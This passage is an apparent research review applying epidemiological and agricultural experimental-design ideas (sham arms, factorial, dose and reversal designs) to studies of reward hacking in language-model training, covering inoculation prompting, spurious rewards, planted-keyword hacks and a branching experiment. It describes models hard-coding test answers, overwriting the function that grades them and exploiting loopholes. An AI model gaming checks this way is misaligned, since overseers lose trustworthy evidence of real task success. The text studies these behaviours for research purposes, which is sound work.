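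Epidemiologists often cannot assign treatments, so they look for comparisons that the suspected cause could not affect but the same biases would. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) sets out this method. For example, older people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter than those who don't. The vaccinated also die less often before flu season, when the vaccine cannot be helping, so part of the winter difference must come from healthier people getting vaccinated. Deaths before the season are a negative control outcome, one that the treatment should not affect. Researchers can also use a negative control exposure, such as a father's smoking in a study of how a mother's smoking affects the fetus. If the father's smoking shows the same association as the mother's, something about the family is probably responsible.

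Training runs have no placebo effect to control for, but sham arms and negative control outcomes still apply. A sham arm gets an edit of the same form as the treatment, without the suspected cause. A negative control outcome is a behaviour that the suspected cause should not affect. Research on inoculation prompting has used both.

### The claim for inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means asking for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leaving the request out at test time. Two teams published the idea in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without this kind of prompt, the model picked up both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish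 at test time but still often wrote in capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to specification gaming. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on Python problems in which every example answer hard-coded the value needed to pass the one visible test. In the inoculated arm, the training prompts also asked for code that works only on that test. The inoculated models hacked less and solved more problems than models trained on the same answers without the request. With two of the four wordings of the request, they also solved more problems than before fine-tuning.

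Both teams offer a similar explanation, which is that training changes a model most where the examples differ from what it would have written anyway. So if the request already makes hard-coded answers likely, training on examples of them does little to make the model hack unasked.

The rival explanation is conditionalisation, in which the model learns to hack mainly when a particular pattern is in the prompt. The model then hacks less at test time because the test prompts lack that pattern. If this explanation is right, any fixed sentence in the training prompts would reduce hacking as much as the request did, regardless of its meaning.

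Both teams anticipated this and ran sham arms. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, a broad shift towards malicious answers on unrelated topics. A prompt describing a model whose code often has subtle errors prevented much of that shift. Their placebo prompt had almost the same wording but replaced the mention of errors with a statement that users often ask for code. Neither the placebo prompt nor a meaningless string of characters prevented the shift.

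In the Python experiment, Wichers and colleagues tried four unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", and these performed much worse than requests to hack. Their experiment on restaurant reviews has a better-matched control. They trained Llama 3 8B on reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high score, so that the model would learn a false rule. An instruction to score ambiance reviews higher largely prevented this. Similar instructions about food or shoe size worked much less well, even though they had the same form and also made the training prompts differ from the test prompts. Results are averages over at least five seeds, or at least ten for the reviews.

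This is good evidence that the content of the prompt matters, but it does not rule out an effect from the mismatch. In their summary, Wichers and colleagues describe irrelevant changes as having a much smaller effect.

They also found that prompts which elicit more of the unwanted behaviour before training tend to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. Part of the correlation may reflect the contrast between relevant and irrelevant prompts, because the calculations include neutral and irrelevant prompts that would be expected to score low on both measures. The fifth case, Qwen-2-7B, fits the explanation poorly, since none of the requests made the model hack before training, yet they still worked as inoculation. The team suggests that this model follows instructions poorly because it was not trained to follow them. But a request that has no effect on the model's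 answers can hardly raise the probability it assigns to the hacked examples, at least at the start of training.

### Irrelevant prompts in seven set-ups

Two of Tan's co-authors later tested the rival explanation more thoroughly. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, adapted seven set-ups from the two original papers. In most of them they tracked a wanted trait, which training should teach, and an unwanted one, which inoculation should block. They added three kinds of arm:

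- Irrelevant prompts, which state for example that Venus spins clockwise, or that the model is a perfume designer in New York. These keep the fixed sentence and the mismatch but remove the request.
- Rephrased inoculation prompts, usually several thousand versions of the same request. These keep the meaning but remove the fixed wording.
- A changed neutral prompt. For example, the model trains with Qwen's default system prompt and takes the test with "You are a helpful assistant". This creates a mismatch without adding anything unusual.

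Riché and Warncke rated the strength of the evidence in each set-up as follows:

| Set-up | Irrelevant prompts suppress a trait | Rephrasing restores a trait | Unwanted trait strongest when training and test prompts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Only when tested without a prompt prefix |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the opposite on new tasks | Strong | Mostly no |
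| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| School of Reward Hacking | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Hard-coded Python answers | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Toxic but persuasive replies | Moderate | Inconclusive | Weak |

Irrelevant sentences suppressed a trait in five of the seven set-ups, and in a few experiments they worked as well as real inoculation prompts. In those cases, part of inoculation's apparent benefit must come from the mismatch.

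The wanted trait, French, works as a negative control outcome because a request for playful answers should stop a model from becoming playful in general but not from learning French. In the first set-up, a single fixed request suppressed both traits. Using thousands of rephrasings instead brought back most of the French and raised playfulness only slightly, as expected if the fixed wording had been holding back everything the model learned.

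Most of the other results were harder to interpret, because rephrasing usually brought back the unwanted trait as well. In School of Reward Hacking, the examples game a stated criterion, for instance by padding a glossary with near-duplicate terms because the user will count them. Two fixed inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment there, and rephrasing removed most of their effect. This could mean that the effect was conditionalisation all along, or varied wording may have slowed down real inoculation because the model had to learn from thousands of different sentences instead of one. Riché and Warncke acknowledge that they cannot separate these possibilities.

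There were clear exceptions. In the Spanish-and-capitals set-up, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more to new tasks. With the medical data, one irrelevant prompt, about a chess player, partly suppressed misalignment for no apparent reason. Each point in the charts comes from a single training run, so a result like this could be chance, especially when researchers try several irrelevant sentences.

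Little of this evidence concerns specification gaming. The only set-up that directly repeated Wichers and colleagues' test of hard-coded answers was inconclusive. School of Reward Hacking does involve gaming, but the aim there was to keep the gaming and suppress emergent misalignment. The results are a strong reason to include irrelevant prompts in studies of gaming, but they don't show how much of the original fall in hard-coding came from the mismatch.

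### Dividing the effect between request and mismatch

Let U be the rate of the unwanted trait after training with the ordinary prompt, S the rate after training with an irrelevant sentence, and I the rate after training with the inoculation prompt. All three models take the same test. Then:

**total reduction = U − I = (U − S) + (S − I)**

U − S is the reduction that any fixed sentence would produce, and S − I is the further reduction from the request. In an invented example where U is 60%, S is 45% and I is 10%, inoculation lowers the rate by 50 points, of which 15 come from the mismatch and 35 from the request. An experimenter whose only control was the untreated arm would attribute all 50 points to the request.

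The division assumes that the sham's irrelevant sentence ties the behaviour to the prompt as strongly as the request does, but a sentence about Venus may be more or less conspicuous than an instruction about code. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In a test of sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" inoculated well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. It is therefore better to use several shams than one, each matched to the treatment in length, position and grammatical form. If the U arm uses the same prompt in training and in the test, it is the only arm without a mismatch between the two. Riché and Warncke recommend using different system prompts for the baseline, the treatment and the test.

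Riché and Warncke also describe a confound that irrelevant prompts can't reveal, which they call the optimal policy confound. If the added instruction asks for exactly what the dataset shows, and the model already complies, it has almost nothing left to learn and ends up behaving much like the original. The unwanted trait stays low because the prompt has blocked training in general, which defeats the purpose if the data also contain something useful to learn. They suspect this confound in one of the prompts for hard-coded Python answers and in prompts for three other set-ups. The only inoculation prompt that worked with insecure code was one they suspect of having this confound.

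Checking whether the model learned anything else from the data can expose this problem. Wichers and colleagues' Python models pass this check, since the best of them solved problems better after training than before. These models still learned something from the examples, perhaps the answer format or Python syntax.

Riché and Warncke write that most of the effect is genuine inoculation when the method works well, and that earlier results point in the right direction even if some are too large. The closely matched placebos in the two original papers support this. In a comment on the post, another researcher reported similar effects of irrelevant prompts in related experiments, but was surprised that such prompts could suppress misalignment while leaving the wanted trait largely intact. Riché and Warncke suggested in reply that the model learns the wanted trait directly from the data in those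 set-ups, while misalignment is a side effect of that learning and may therefore be easier to confine to one context.

The distinction matters because a model that has tied hacking to a phrase can still hack when a similar phrase appears. Inoculation may leave some of this tendency even if it passes every sham control. When the prompt explicitly asked for hacks, Qwen 2.5 hacked more after inoculated training than after ordinary training on the same data.

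### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

The experiments described above all used supervised fine-tuning. Another experiment tried inoculation during RL in the overwrite-tests environment, where a model could earn full marks by replacing the function that graded it. The aim was to find system prompts that made the untrained model hack more and presented hacking as acceptable. Results varied widely between runs, with some models rarely hacking at test time and others learning the exploit almost completely. The most protective wording combined a request to pass the tests with a description of the loophole, but it also harmed honest coding the most.

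With three seeds per arm and results this scattered, the average is a poor guide to what inoculation does in a typical run. In RL, a prompt that encourages hacking also produces more hacks for the grader to reward, which cannot happen in fine-tuning, where the example answers are fixed. The model may find the loophole early in one inoculated run and hack thousands of times, but find it late in another. An irrelevant system prompt would control for the mismatch between training and test, but runs with that prompt would probably contain fewer early hacks. Researchers would have to log those hacks to tell whether a difference in the finished models came from the meaning of the prompt or from how much hacking had been rewarded.

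### When random rewards raise test scores

Sham rewards are harder to design than they look, because they can improve the model too. To test whether RL improves a model because it rewards correct answers, researchers can keep the rest of the procedure and assign the rewards by coin toss. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GRPO, the algorithm used in the overwrite-tests environment. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The first version of the paper also reports gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect labels and 13.8 from rewarding only the format of the answer.

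Training with correct feedback raised the score 29 points above the untrained model's, but fewer than 8 points above the score from training with sham feedback. A comparison with the untrained model alone would therefore have overstated the benefit of correct feedback. Sham feedback worked much less well on other models, and Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing from it.

Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards partly to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a word's probability. Random rewards should otherwise cancel out over many answers, since they push a given word's probability up as often as down. Once the probability has passed a limit, clipping blocks rewards that would push it further but not those that would bring it back. With the usual limit of 20%, a word that started at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, so clipping can favour a move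 in either direction. A word that started at 85% has limits of 68% and 102%. Its probability can't exceed 100%, so it can cross only the lower limit, and clipping can only favour raising it. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes out a solution as computer code without running it, and its answers tend to be better when it does. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

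#### The leakage-free test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling the test (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, AAAI, March 2026). They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark newer than the model, it did so for none of the problems.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have seen them before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and held back 300 for testing. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. They did produce small, erratic gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems, and Wu and colleagues attribute these to the model learning the answer format. Rewarding the worse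 answers made performance collapse.

The reanalysis also found a fault in the untreated arm. The original model did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template than with the bare question, so much of the apparent gain from RL only brought the model up to the score it already got without the template. An untreated control is a fair baseline only if it is tested under the conditions where it performs best.

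The leakage-free test serves the same purpose as counting deaths before the flu season, because memorised answers can't help there. But leakage isn't the only difference between the new problems and MATH-500. The new problems are long calculations with awkward decimals, and exact answers were so rare that Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses during training. The habit of writing code might also help less on such problems. The lack of a gain on them fits the memory explanation well, but it doesn't rule out Shao and colleagues' explanation for the original result.

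Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces memorised answers to particular layers of the model. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumes that such gains come from memory and cannot test whether they do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists contamination, clipping and the general strength of the model as competing explanations, and calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

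### Choosing a sham

Random rewards were a useful sham treatment because they raised MATH-500 scores, showing that most of the measured gain did not require correct feedback. They also changed the model a great deal, so they would have been a poor substitute for an untreated control. Researchers therefore need to compare the treatment with the sham to measure the effect of the suspected cause, and the sham with no treatment to measure the effect of everything else in the training. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious rewards as a diagnostic control for RL methods in general.

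The effect of a sham also depends on the model and the prompt, so a sham result from one experiment cannot serve as the control for another. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to a version of OLMo-2 for responding to strings of random tokens. The outcome was sharply different when the string came with a standard instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The reward carried no information about correct answers in either case, so the instruction must have made the difference, probably by prompting useful behaviour that some of the random updates reinforced.

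If a model already writes special cases for tests in most of its answers, training it with random rewards might strengthen the habit, even though loopholes earned no more reward than honest work. An experimenter who compared a loophole arm only with the untrained model would mistakenly attribute that increase to the loophole. None of these studies has tested this, but the code habit in Qwen makes it plausible.

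Random rewards also remove too much to isolate a loophole. They stop paying for hacks, but they stop paying for honest solutions as well. The right sham depends on which part of the treatment is under suspicion:

- If the suspicion is that hacks teach the model to hack because they pay, the sham can be the arm that the overwrite-tests study lacked, with the same prompts but a locked test function, so that only honest work pays.
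- If any rare source of easy reward might have the same effect, the sham can give the same bonus for something harmless, such as defining an unused function with a particular name. A model that learns this trick and still doesn't tamper with tests elsewhere would show that easy reward alone is not enough.
- If the updates themselves might matter, researchers can shuffle the rewards among the 16 answers to each problem. The average and spread of the rewards stay the same, and only their link to the answers disappears.

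An opposite treatment reverses the suspected cause, which goes further than a sham. The mirror-image documents about graders did this for beliefs, and Wu and colleagues' inverted rewards did it for feedback. If extra practice at arithmetic had been enough to improve the model, inverted rewards should have helped too, but performance collapsed. A larger gap between opposite treatments could still come from either one, so it helps to include a neutral arm.

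Each control arm removes a different rival explanation:

| Arm | What its runs receive | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | No further training, and the same test with a prompt that suits the model | The model already gamed this often |
| Same-compute | The same number of training steps on the ordinary task, without the suspected cause | Any further training of this length would have changed gaming as much |
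| Sham | A change of the same form, without the suspected active ingredient | Any edit of this kind would have worked, for example by making training prompts differ from test prompts |
| Opposite treatment | The same topic and format, with the claim or reward reversed | Exposure to the topic changed the behaviour, whichever way the claim or reward pointed |

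## Factorial, dose and reversal designs

Comparing a treated arm with a well-matched sham can show that one factor causes gaming in one set-up. Researchers may also want to know whether the factor has the same effect alongside other causes, whether a smaller amount causes less gaming, and whether gaming stops once they remove the factor. Agricultural, medical and behavioural researchers developed designs to answer these questions, which also work for training runs with some changes.

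### Blocks and combinations in field trials

Soil fertility varies across a field, so a fertiliser can appear to work because it went on the better soil. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) set out principles for dealing with this problem. He wanted to make comparisons more precise and to get a valid estimate of their error, two aims that he thought experimenters had confused.

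Blocking makes comparisons more precise. The experimenter divides the field into blocks of neighbouring plots, puts every treatment in every block, and compares treatments only within blocks, so differences in fertility between blocks cancel out. Randomly assigning treatments within each of several blocks gives a valid estimate of error.

Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, describes a trial without these precautions. In 1852, Rothamsted laid out a barley field with each nitrogen treatment in its own strip. All four plots that received rape cake did better than all four that received no nitrogen, but a gradual change in fertility across the strips could have produced the same result.

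A block is a set of training runs that share something likely to affect the outcome, such as the week, the type of chip, the software version or the starting checkpoint. A team that has four arms and can do four runs a week should run each arm once a week, so that any change between weeks affects all the arms equally.

Fisher also opposed the common advice to ask one question at a time. Yates quotes his recommendation of "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire" and gives an example of research on a new crop. One team looks for the best variety while another tests fertilisers on the variety it currently thinks is best. After three years, the first team announces a better variety. The fertiliser results then apply to a variety that nobody will grow, and the first team has compared its varieties at a fertiliser level that will not be used. A factorial experiment avoids this by testing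 every variety with every level of fertiliser.

In a trial on peas, nitrogen added 47.8 pounds to the total yield of six plots without potash, but only 19.6 pounds with potash. A team that gave potash to all its plots would have concluded that nitrogen hardly worked. Yates found that the difference between the two figures could have been due to chance, and recommended using the average, 33.7 pounds, unless other trials showed the same pattern.

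Research on specification gaming often still changes one thing at a time. *SimHack*, which tries to predict when hacking will begin, started from one reference recipe and separately varied the model's size, the number of answers per problem, the learning rate and the order of the prompts. This is a reasonable way to check whether its predictions hold for other recipes, but it can't show whether a high learning rate matters more in a large model than in a small one.

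### An invented two-by-two experiment

Suppose that researchers suspect both a loophole and bad training examples. They train models with every combination of the two and get these average hack rates, which are invented:

| | Without bad examples | With bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole closed | 0% | 0% |
| Loophole open | 10% | 80% |

Researchers who start with neither factor and add each one alone will measure an effect of 10 points for the loophole and 0 for the examples, and will probably conclude that the examples are harmless. Researchers who start with both factors and remove each one alone will measure a drop of 80 points from closing the loophole and 70 from deleting the examples.

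The factorial experiment contains all of these comparisons. The average effects are:

**loophole: ½ [(10 − 0) + (80 − 0)] = 45 points**

**examples: ½ [(0 − 0) + (80 − 10)] = 35 points**

The interaction is the difference between the loophole's two effects, 80 − 10 = 70 points. (Yates halves this figure so that interactions have the same precision as average effects, and papers differ on the convention.) With an interaction this large, the averages are poor summaries. The loophole's average effect is 45 points, but opening it raises hacking by either 10 or 80 points, depending on the examples.

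In the *Countdown-Code* experiment, cheats made up about 1% of the training examples. The loophole was always open, so the experiment filled only the bottom row of such a table. The top row would show whether the cheats can cause hacking even when hacking isn't rewarded.

Factorial experiments also use runs efficiently. With 24 runs, a one-at-a-time design has three arms of eight and estimates each effect by comparing eight runs with eight. A factorial design has four cells of six and estimates each average effect from all 24 runs, comparing 12 with 12. The one-at-a-time design would need 36 runs to match that precision. This calculation assumes that results vary equally in every cell, which is often untrue of hack rates because results don't vary at all in a cell where no run hacks. The factorial design is also less precise about the loophole's effect at one level of the other factor, because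 that comparison uses only six runs against six.

Whether two causes interact depends partly on the scale used to measure their effects. If the hack rate is 2% with neither cause, 10% with either one and 50% with both, the second cause adds 8 percentage points on its own and 40 alongside the first, which is a large interaction. But it multiplies the rate by five in both cases, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. Yates warns that the statistician provisionally imposes the rule that effects add, and that the rule isn't implicit in the data. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

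#### Splitting plots

Some treatments are awkward to apply to small plots, so agricultural researchers often apply one treatment to a whole plot and then divide the plot to test another. Yates describes an oats trial with 18 plots, each sown with one of three varieties and divided into four parts that received different amounts of nitrogen. The trial measured the effect of nitrogen more precisely than the differences between varieties, because parts of the same plot had similar soil. The error variance was 3.4 times as large for varieties as for nitrogen.

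Training has a similar structure when RL follows fine-tuning. A team could fine-tune four models with bad examples and four without, then train two copies of each with RL, one with the loophole open and one with it closed. This gives 16 finished models but only eight separate fine-tuning runs. The estimate of the loophole's effect should be fairly precise because it compares copies of the same fine-tuned model. The estimate of the bad examples' effect is based on only eight fine-tuned models, so counting all 16 finished models as independent would exaggerate its certainty.

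### Gao's four rewards

*What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) reports a preregistered 2 × 2 × 2 factorial experiment on RL rewards. This single-author study is about accuracy on reasoning problems, not specification gaming. Most of the work was done in a simulator that represents each problem by one number, the probability that the model's most common answer is right.

The study compares four conditions. In the first, the model gets no further training. In the others, it gets random rewards, rewards for agreeing with the most common answer in its group, or rewards for being right. If *a* is the accuracy under each condition, then:

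**a(true) − a(none) = [a(random) − a(none)] + [a(majority) − a(random)] + [a(true) − a(majority)]**

This equation holds for any four numbers because the middle terms cancel. Its usefulness depends on what each bracket isolates. Gao interprets the first bracket as the effect of training on noise, the second as the gain from making the model more consistent, and the third as the value of checking answers against the truth. Researchers who report only the difference between true and random rewards combine the last two effects.

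In the simulator, the split depended heavily on how good the model was to begin with:

| How often the model's most common answer is right | Majority minus random | True minus majority |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −7.6 points | 26.9 points |
| 50% | 7.9 points | 20.7 points |
| 80% | 11.6 points | 0.7 points |

Rewarding agreement with a model's most common answer is nearly as good as rewarding correctness when that answer is usually right, but it reinforces mistakes when the answer is usually wrong.

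The factorial experiment crossed the type of reward (true or majority) with the model's starting strength (80% or 35%) and with a filter that discards groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong. The filter made almost no difference. The reported effects were 0.091 for the type of reward, 0.231 for starting strength and −0.089 for their interaction.

The paper reports an interaction ratio of 0.385, but by its own definition the ratio should be 0.98. It defines the ratio as the interaction (0.089) divided by the effect of the reward (0.091), but the reported figure divides the interaction by the effect of starting strength (0.231). The paper also compares the ratio with a threshold of 0.03 that it had set for the interaction itself. Neither error changes the conclusion, since the interaction exceeds the threshold and the correct ratio is larger than the reported one.

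The printed effects also seem to be half the size that Yates's definitions would give. In the simulator's main results, true rewards beat majority rewards by 34.8 points when the starting strength was 35% and by 0.7 points when it was 80%. The average gain is about 18 points, twice the printed 0.091, and the two gains differ by 34 points, nearly four times the printed interaction. Coding a factorial experiment this way is legitimate, but readers who take 0.091 as the average gain will underestimate it by half.

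There are better reasons to doubt that the results apply to real models. Random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores in Shao and colleagues' experiment but changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points in the simulator, so the simulator evidently lacks whatever produced the gain. The paper's "re-audits" of published results are also simulations, with settings chosen to resemble the original models.

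Gao did train two small real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, for 80 steps under each reward. Compared with random rewards, majority rewards led to a score 4 points higher in Qwen and 2 points lower in Llama. Gao interprets this as the predicted change of sign, but the test had only 50 problems, so the 2-point difference in Llama is a single problem. Llama was also supposed to be the weaker model, but it scored 50% before training and Qwen scored 44%.

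Researchers could still use the sequence of rewards to study gaming by measuring hack rates after no training, random rewards, rewards from sound tests, and rewards from tests with a loophole. The difference in hack rates between the last two arms would estimate the effect of the loophole, provided that nothing else changed between them. Repeating the sequence with weak and strong models would show whether that effect depends on the starting model, as the value of true rewards did in the simulator.

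### Testing several doses

Comparing a factor's presence with its absence tests only two amounts of it. Drug developers have good reason to test more than two doses. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, notes in *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994) that companies often first sold drugs at doses later recognised as excessive. For example, the first studies of AZT in people with AIDS used a high dose, and later studies found that lower doses worked as well with far milder side effects.

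The guidance favours randomly assigning patients to several fixed doses over a wide range. Many trials instead raise each patient's dose until it works or causes problems. This confuses the effect of the dose with the effect of time, because many patients improve anyway. Patients who respond poorly also end up on the highest doses, which can make those doses look less effective than moderate ones.

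In a training experiment, the dose could be the share of bad examples, the share of problems with an open loophole, or the size of the reward for using it. If researchers increase the dose within one run until hacking appears, they can't tell whether the higher dose or the longer training caused it. Each run should therefore keep its dose constant.

The FDA also warns that doses can look equally effective if they are all too high or too close together. This may have happened with Llama 3.2 3B in *Countdown-Code*, where hacking ended near 80% at all three doses of cheats. Much smaller doses would show where the effect begins.

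Total exposure may matter more than the dose at any one time. A loophole that is open on 10% of problems for 1,000 steps gives the model as many opportunities as one that is open on 50% for 200 steps. Researchers can separate the effects of total exposure and dose by varying both the share of problems and the length of training. FDA guidance on control groups describes a similar factorial design that combines several doses of one drug with several doses of another.

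### Planted keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that offers RL training as a service, varied conditions around a very simple hack. Llama 3.2 1B wrote short texts while training secretly rewarded a particular word. In most of the experiments, the prompt set rules that a program could check, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The reward was:

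**reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score**

The visible score measures how well the text follows the rules, the hidden score is 1 if the text contains the planted word, and w is the weight on the hidden score. The prompt never mentions the word, so measuring the hack requires no judgement.

One series of runs asked for a story about an ancient forest, without the extra rules, and planted a different word each time:

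| Planted word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

This looks like a dose-response curve with the starting frequency as the dose, but the researchers changed the frequency by changing the word, and words differ in other ways. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story as a copper key, while "Tuesday" led the model to write a different sort of story, with more iron and rivers. The word's awkwardness may have slowed its spread as much as its rarity did. Planting several words at each frequency would help, as would fine-tuning the model to use one word at several frequencies.

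The lowest frequencies are also uncertain. All six percentages correspond to whole-number counts out of 640. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times, which is too few to rank them.

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare for RL to amplify. The "Tuesday" run supports this for a word that appears about once in 600 stories, but not for much rarer hacks, because RL can't reward an answer that the model never gives. If each step used 128 answers, as the stated batch size suggests, a 100-step run produced 12,800 answers. A hack with a starting frequency of one in a million would have only about a 1.3% chance of appearing at least once in such a run, unless training on other things made it more common.

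#### A curve that may change direction

A second series kept the word "silver" and changed how the visible task was scored. "Silver" appeared in half of the answers after 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, 77 steps when seven rules counted, and 58 steps when all the rules counted. When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, this took 38 steps. Comparing only the easiest rule with the full set would have missed the slowest condition and suggested that difficulty mattered little. The FDA recommends parallel groups with several doses partly because the response to a drug can also rise and then fall.

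Prime Intellect attributes the pattern to competition between the two rewards. If the visible task is already solved, or too hard to improve at, all the answers in a group get similar visible scores, so whether an answer scores above average depends on the planted word. At moderate difficulty, the model can still get more reward by following the rules better.

Difficulty had a simpler effect in models that had finished training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text-based games with planted exploits, and hacking rose steadily with difficulty in most models and games. This doesn't conflict with the results from models in training, because nothing competes for updates once training ends. Difficulty can have one effect on whether a finished model hacks and a different effect on how quickly a model learns to hack.

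The planted-keyword experiments have a serious weakness, however. The post reports one result per condition and no number of seeds, so we can't tell whether 77 steps really differs from 58. The same problem affects its tests of prompt wording, which combined three wordings with two model sizes:

| Instruction added to the prompt | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 steps | 66 steps |
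| Do not write about metals | 41 steps | 53 steps |
| You may optimise for any scoring pattern | 51 steps | No takeover within 100 steps |

In this factorial design, permission appears to speed up the hack in the smaller model and delay it in the larger one. That would be an interaction, but with one run in each cell, ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern. Prime Intellect puts the cost of a run at $0.64, so ten seeds for each of the four scoring conditions above would have cost only about $26.

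### Removing the cause partway through

In a reversal design, researchers measure a person's behaviour, introduce a treatment, and then withdraw it to see whether the behaviour returns to its earlier level. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* gives the example of a stop-smoking programme that begins just as cigarette prices rise. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the programme from that of the price rise. If smoking falls during the programme and rises again when it stops, while prices stay high, the programme probably caused the fall.

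Medical researchers use a related design, the crossover trial. Half the patients receive treatment A and then B, and the other half receive B and then A, with a gap between them for the first treatment to wear off. Each patient serves as their own control, which removes much of the variation between people. The design suits treatments with brief effects, such as painkillers. The FDA advises that researchers usually need parallel groups when an outcome is delayed, persistent or irreversible.

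Crossover designs suit experiments on finished models, because a new session keeps no trace of the earlier one. They don't suit training experiments, because training changes the model's weights. If researchers open a loophole for 200 steps and then close it, the model keeps whatever it learned about exploits, and this carry-over affects everything that follows.

Yates suggested using identical twins as blocks of two. Medical researchers can't copy a patient, but a researcher training a model can copy a checkpoint as many times as necessary. The copies are exactly alike if they include the optimiser's state, the running averages that some training algorithms use to scale their updates. Any later difference between the branches must then come from the treatment or from chance after the split, so each branch still needs several runs. Branching from several independently trained checkpoints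 is also important, because copies of one model show only how that model responds.

#### Seven branches from one model

Beigi and colleagues tested what happens when the reward changes during training on their programming problems with three loopholes. At about step 180, when the model was hacking in 40% of its answers, they made seven copies and continued training them without telling them about any change. This branching design resembles a withdrawal trial, in which patients already taking a drug either continue or stop.

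| Reward after the split | Result |
|---|---|
| Flawed tests with one loophole left open (three branches, one per loophole) | After 60 steps, 49% to 61% of answers used the remaining loophole |
| Flawed tests with all three loopholes closed | The model could still explain the exploits when asked |
| True reward | Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3% |
| Random reward | Hack-like answers fell to between 4% and 7% |
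| True reward for 80 steps, then the original flawed tests | Hacking passed 25% again within 22 steps |

The three branches with one loophole left open differed only in which loophole was still rewarded, and in each of them that loophole accounted for 85% to 91% of the hacks. The reward after step 180 therefore determined which exploit the model used. This also means that closing some of the loopholes in an environment may only redirect the hacking.

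The branch with random rewards helps to explain why hacking stopped under the true reward. Hacking mostly disappeared in this branch too, even though honest work earned no more than hacking, which suggests that the habit needed continued reward. Random rewards might have kept the hacking going, because they can strengthen an existing habit, as they did with Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing code. However, random updates may also have made the model worse at writing exploits that work, and failed exploits didn't count as hacks.

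#### What the model kept

Switching to the true reward suppressed hacking but did not remove the three skills that Beigi and colleagues had linked to it: judging correctness, predicting the grader and seeing exploits. They tested each skill with one question about a fixed set of hacked solutions. The model gave clear and specific answers to all three questions for 74% of the solutions before the switch and about 73% after it. Under random rewards, the figure fell to about 15%.

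The model also resumed frequent hacking in only 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it took to reach that level in its original training. This difference shows that the model had changed by step 260, but it doesn't show that earlier hacking was responsible. By then, the model had also had much more practice at programming, which could have made exploits easier to find.

The paper also examined 200 checkpoints from before hacking became frequent, which suggest a fairer comparison for the branch that returned to the flawed tests. Checkpoints with hack rates below 5% and high scores on the three questions reached a hack rate of about 37% within 20 steps, rising at least as fast as that branch did. The true reward may therefore have returned the model to a stage shortly before hacking first became frequent, from which hacking would have risen quickly anyway.

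The remaining hacks could also explain some of the speed, because a model that still hacks in 3% of its answers can be rewarded for hacking from the first step. In the planted-keyword experiments, a word that began in 1.56% of stories took over in 18 steps, while one that began in 0.31% took 45. Those experiments used a much smaller model and a simpler hack, so the comparison is only suggestive.

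The experiment lacks a control model trained on the true reward from the start for 260 steps and only then given the flawed tests. If that model also began hacking within about 22 steps, earlier experience of hacking would not be needed to explain the rapid return. If it took much longer, carry-over from the earlier hacking would be the better explanation. The paper also doesn't report how many times each branch was repeated, so the variation around these figures is unknown.

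#### Staggered starts

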